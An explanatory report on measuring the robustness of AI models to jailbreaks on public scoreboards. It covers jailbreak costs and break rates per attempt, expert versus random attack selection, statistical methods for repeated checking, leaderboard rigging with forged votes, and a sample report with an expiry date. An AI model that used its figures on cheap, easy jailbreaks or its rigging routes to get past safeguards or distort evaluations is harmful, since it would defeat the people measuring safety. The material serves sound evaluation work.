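| FAR.AI's average spending per jailbreak found | $58 | $278 |
| Expected cost if the attacker screens combinations cheaply first | $164 | $393 |
| Expected cost if the attacker tests every combination fully | $925 | $3,300 |

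The last two rows give the median across the five domains. The estimates also discount near-copies of the same jailbreak, whereas the average spending counts each copy separately. This may be why the two methods give different weak points for Grok. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts average spending for cyberattacks at $24, the lowest of Grok's domains. The screening estimate for cyberattacks is $206, the highest of the domains in which FAR.AI found a jailbreak.

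The leaderboard lists a cost above $14,200 for both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a statistical lower bound, and it is the same for both models in every domain, so it can't show which is more robust.

Dollar costs can become outdated even if the model stays the same. If its developer halves the price of using it, breaking it costs half as much. Attackers also learn which techniques work. About 1.8% of random combinations were universal jailbreaks against Gemini, compared with 46% of the expert's choices. An attacker picking at random would need about 56 tries on average to find one, while an attacker with the expert's knowledge would need about two. Once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, other attackers can use it without searching.

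Another measure is how long experts take to find a first break. It captures creative attacks that a fixed set leaves out, but it depends on who the experts are, and they get faster as they gain experience and better tools. Short tests also make models look stronger. Suppose a team would need 100 hours on average to break a model, and is equally likely to succeed in any hour. It has a 67% chance of finding nothing in 40 hours and a 30% chance in 120. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks before a release. A scoreboard should therefore include the testing time with the result, as in "no break in 40 hours".

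Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model. For requests about chemical weapons, this was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one break in 100 would be 76% for Astra and 99.7% for Neon. If attackers then gained half a logit of skill, Astra's figure would rise to 90%, while Neon's could hardly rise. The single-attempt rate is therefore better for tracking change.

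Testers need to directly measure the chance of a break over many attempts. If 1.4% of attacks always work and the rest never do, repeating the same attack 100 times doesn't raise its chance of success. The relevant number of attempts also grows as attackers automate their work, so a test limited to ten attempts may soon be unrealistic.

### Why ordinary intervals fail on a live scoreboard

An ordinary 95% interval is designed to be read once, at a sample size chosen in advance. A live scoreboard is read repeatedly, which gives readers more chances to be misled. Suppose two models are equally robust, and an organiser compares them at 20 evenly spaced points as the results accumulate. The chance that at least one comparison shows a statistically significant difference is about 25%. With 100 comparisons, it is about 37%.

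Developers' reactions to bad weeks can also distort a scoreboard. Suppose a model suffers ten breaks a week on average, and its developer releases a patch after any week with 16 or more. Chance alone will produce two or three such weeks a year. The following week will again have about ten breaks on average, so even a useless patch will appear to cut breaks by more than a third. If developers withdraw models after bad weeks and leave them up after good ones, the remaining results will make the models look more robust than they are.

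Anytime-valid methods solve the problem of repeated checking by controlling the chance of error over all the times anyone might look, including times chosen because the results seem interesting. One way to build them is to treat the evidence as a series of bets.

Suppose organisers run every attack on models A and B and want to show that B is more robust. They ignore attacks that break both models or neither. When an attack breaks exactly one, an imaginary gambler bets that the broken model is A. The gambler starts with 1 unit and always stakes a tenth of the current total, so a win multiplies the total by 1.1 and a loss multiplies it by 0.9.

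If the models are equally robust, these bets are fair, and the gambler's expected total stays at 1. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the chance of such a total ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The organisers can therefore check the total after every attack and declare B more robust the first time it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false declaration.

Only attacks that break exactly one of the two models count. If A is the broken model in 60% of these, the gambler needs about 200 of them. When the models have break rates of 3% and 2%, only about one attack in 20 counts, so the organisers would need to run roughly 4,100 attacks on both models.

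An interval for one model's break rate can be built from imaginary pairs of gamblers, one pair for each possible rate. In each pair, one gambler bets that the true rate is higher and the other that it is lower. The interval contains every rate whose pair has never reached an average total of 20. It is typically one and a half to two times as wide as an ordinary interval. It also assumes that the break rate stays the same, and after a patch there is no longer a single true rate for it to contain.

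### Protection against rigging

Anyone who can add results to a scoreboard can try to manipulate it. In simulations by earlier researchers, 381 dishonest votes moved a weak model up four places on Chatbot Arena. Developers can also test many private versions and publish only the best, or train a model on the test itself.

A red-teaming contest would be easy to rig. Suppose attackers have broken a model 200 times in 10,000 attempts. If people working for its developer submit 2,500 hopeless attacks from new accounts, the break rate falls from 2% to 1.6%. A rating system that estimates skill would give the model less credit for resisting these weak attackers, but the system would be more vulnerable to rigging if the same accounts first earned a high rating against other models.

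Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, extend the betting method to allow for rigging. Alongside the claim that one model leads another, the scoreboard publishes the number of corrupted records that the claim can withstand. With at least 95% probability, and at all times simultaneously, either the claim is correct or more than that number of records were corrupt. The number is

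B = ln(0.05 × W) / c, rounded down

where W is the gambler's current total and c is the most that one corrupt record can add to the logarithm of W. With the stakes above, a forged win adds at most ln 1.1, or 0.095. Turning a real loss into a win adds up to ln(1.1/0.9), or 0.201. If the gambler has 1,000 units, the claim can withstand 41 forged records or 19 altered ones.

The guarantee sets no limit on the attackers' budget. They can watch every published figure, wait for a close comparison and add all their fake records at once. But the scoreboard must use the higher cost if attackers can see real results before altering them. The method counts records rather than people, so a claim that withstands 1,000 forged votes offers little protection if one person can cheaply open 1,000 accounts.

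Khosravi and Huo tested the method on 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes. They took three pairs of closely matched models and simulated a burst of forged votes for the slightly weaker model in each pair. The table shows how often each method then ranked the weaker model higher.

| Method | No forged votes | 100 forged votes | 400 forged votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interval, checked repeatedly | 7% | 40% | 100% |
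| Betting without an allowance for rigging | 0% | 22% | 99% |
| Betting with the allowance | 0% | 1% | 1% |

On the real votes, claims about clearly separated models could withstand up to about 2,000 forged votes, but closer comparisons were fragile. The claim that GPT-4o led Claude 3.5 Sonnet could withstand 53 forged votes on its own, but when the scoreboard made claims about every pair of models at once, the evidence was too weak to support it even with no forged votes.

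The method can also correct for private testing. When a developer chose the best of 27 equally good versions, an uncorrected test wrongly declared it better than an equally good rival 52% of the time. Raising the required total 27 times, from 20 to 540, reduced this to 2.5%. But the organisers have to know how many versions the developer tried. Khosravi and Huo also don't settle what to do when somebody suppresses genuine results, so their guarantee doesn't cover a developer who withdraws a model after a bad week.

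None of this removes drift. In another simulation, with no rigging, one model won 60% of the first 1,000 comparisons and 40% of the rest. When the advantage switched, nearly every run supported the claim that this model was better, typically with enough evidence to withstand 109 forged records. The claim remained supported for a median of 420 more comparisons, although the other model was by then stronger.

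The claim was true as Khosravi and Huo define it, because it says only that the first model has had an advantage at some point. A second version of the claim, that the first model has led on average so far, remained true for 1,000 comparisons after the switch. But buyers want to know which model is better now, and a new test begun at the switch did not favour the first model in any of 2,000 runs. Organisers should therefore commit in advance to starting a new test at every announced patch.

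### A model report with an expiry date

The table shows what a useful report could look like for an imaginary system called Alder 3.2, released on 12 October to replace Alder 3.1.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| System tested | Alder 3.2, with the instructions and filters released on 12 October |
| Dates of testing | 13 October to 30 November |
| Recent break rate | 1.4% (42 breaks in 3,000 attempts on version 3.2) |
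| Pooled break rate | 2.6% (332 breaks in 13,000 attempts on both versions) |
| Fixed attacks | 400 sealed attacks, which succeeded 40% of the time on version 3.1 and 18% on version 3.2 |
| Live attackers on the old version | 2.9% before October, 4.1% from October (82 breaks in 2,000 attempts) |
| Attacker pool | 120 people, 35 of whom had also attacked version 3.1 before October |
| Expert effort | Two specialists found their first break after 31 hours |
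| Judge | The same AI judge throughout, with people confirming every break |
| 95% interval on 30 November | 0.9% to 2.2% |
| Drift assumption | Typical change of 17 rating points a week between announced updates |
| Expiry | At the next announced update, or when the upper end of the interval reaches 3% |

The recent rate should come first because it describes the version on sale. The pooled rate lets readers connect the report with older publications, but it should not determine the ranking.

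The attackers' break rate on the unchanged old version rose from 2.9% to 4.1%, which means they improved by about 0.4 logits. During the same weeks they broke the new version only 1.4% of the time, so the update added about 1.1 logits of robustness. Comparing the new version's 1.4% with the old version's earlier 2.9% would have suggested a gain of only 0.7 logits. The sealed attacks also indicate a gain of 1.1 logits, which makes it less likely that the update only blocks familiar attacks or only works against this group of attackers.

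People need to check the breaks because even a good judge's errors can distort such low rates. If the judge wrongly counted 1% of failed attempts as breaks, about 30 of the 42 reported breaks could be mistakes. People should also review a sample of the apparent failures to estimate how many breaks the judge missed.

To allow for differences between attackers, the interval is calculated as if the 120 participants were 40 equally active people, because some were much more active than others. An ordinary interval is suitable because the organisers chose the publication date in advance. If they updated it every day, they would need an anytime-valid interval, which would be about 0.7% to 2.7%.

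Without new attempts, the interval widens each week. Its upper end reaches 3% after about 11 weeks, and the scoreboard should then mark the result as expired and remove it from the current ranking. The 3% limit is a policy choice, and a hospital might set a lower one than a games company.

If the developer does not announce its updates, the organisers should use the earlier estimate for hidden changes, 48 points a week, instead of 17. The report would then expire after about ten days.

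### Objections to reporting this much

Cost is the most serious objection. Axios reports that thorough tests of models' security skills are becoming prohibitively expensive. Alder's report takes 5,000 live attempts, 2,000 of them on a version that nobody can buy any more. An organiser who can't afford those 2,000 could omit the old version and say that the cause of the change is unknown. It would be worse to report the same narrow interval from fewer attempts.

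Testing in stages can also save money. Timm and colleagues first ran each combination on 40 requests, then used the full set of 360 only for combinations that did well. For four models, the first stage took 240,000 tests, while running every combination on the full set would have taken 2.16 million. A scoreboard could run a small set of sealed attacks every week and bring in live attackers when the results change. It would still need live tests at regular intervals to detect new kinds of attack.

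Developers and organisers also have reasons for secrecy. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, and MLCommons conceals its attacks and the design of its judge. Secrecy makes the tests harder to game, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tests have changed. One solution is to publish a cryptographic hash of each attack set, a short code that would change if anyone altered the set. Authorised reviewers could check the code against the actual attacks. With these codes, 0DIN's readers would know whether the 1,697 probes in September were the same as those in July.

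Many readers want to know which model is best, and a ranking can still help them if it shows ties. Khosravi and Huo applied their method to the results of 11 models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks. The six best models solved between 72.8% and 76.8% of the tasks, too close to rank any of them above another on the evidence. A safety scoreboard could list such models as joint first. Buyers who need a yes or no could use a threshold, such as an upper limit of 3% for Alder. FAR.AI's minimum standard works somewhat like this, since failing it reveals a known weakness but passing it does not prove that a model is secure.

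Finally, a scoreboard may help attackers choose a target. Timm and colleagues warn that people who fail to break one model will try others. But FAR.AI spent less than $300 on each universal jailbreak it found against the two weaker models, so keeping those models' names secret would not stop a determined attacker for long. Secrecy would also take away a reason for buyers to choose a safer model. FAR.AI withheld the working attacks from the public and gave companies the full report before publication.

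The case for publishing detailed results is stronger when developers can repair their models. FAR.AI reports separate costs for chemical, biological and nuclear requests, but the companies it tested control their own servers and so can patch their models. MLCommons tested downloadable models, and nobody can recall the copies people already have. It publishes results on indiscriminate weapons only as an average across models, and expects to keep doing so even when it has margins of error.
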